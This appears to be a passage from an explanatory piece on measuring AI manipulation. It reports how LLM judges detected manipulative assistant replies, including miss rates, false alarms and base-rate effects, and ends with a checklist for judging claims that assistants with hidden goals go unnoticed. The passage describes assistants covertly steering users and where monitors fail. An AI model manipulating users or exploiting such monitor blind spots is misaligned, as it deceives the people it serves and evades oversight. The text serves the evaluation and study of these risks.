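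The team also tried giving the judges definitions of all ten kinds of manipulation. GPT-4.1's misses fell from 20% to 9%, but its false alarms rose from 19% to 29%. For o3, misses fell from 52% to 33% and false alarms rose from 3% to 13%. The paper counts this as an improvement, which it is on a test set where half the replies are manipulative. But sensitivity (d′) barely rose for GPT-4.1 (from 1.7 to 1.9) and fell for o3 (from 1.8 to 1.6), so the definitions mostly made the judges more likely to flag any reply. If 1% of replies were manipulative, the share of o3's flags that were correct would drop from 14% to 5%.

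Some of the judges' false alarms may have been correct, because a reply could contain a different kind of manipulation from the one the team had put there. Srivastav and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled what counts as manipulation-free behaviour in a deployed assistant, where helpful persuasion is hard to separate from steering. In their test set they could compare a manipulative reply with a clean one from the same model, but an auditor of a real product has no clean version to use.

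### Checks for a reader of a stealth claim

1. Look for the false-alarm rate. If there isn't one, the hit rate shows only how many people reported suspicion, whatever the reason.
2. Read how the team built the honest assistant. It should use the same model and write about as much as the covert one, and the people who used it should not have drifted towards one option without good reason.
3. Make sure that both rates come from the same question, which the team asked before the debriefing and over the same dates.
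4. Find out what the "detection rate" counts. A share of people, an average score and a share of correct picks can differ several-fold in the same study.
5. Be careful with rates near 0% or 100%, where a small gap can conceal a real ability to tell the assistants apart.
6. If the authors report "no significant difference", find the confidence interval and compare its upper end with the baseline. An increase of 5 points matters more when the baseline is 5% than when it is 40%.
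7. If participants had a warning, a label or a lesson, look for a group that had the same help with an honest assistant.
8. If the claim is about assistants in everyday use, ask how common hidden goals are there, and recalculate the share of suspicions that would be correct.
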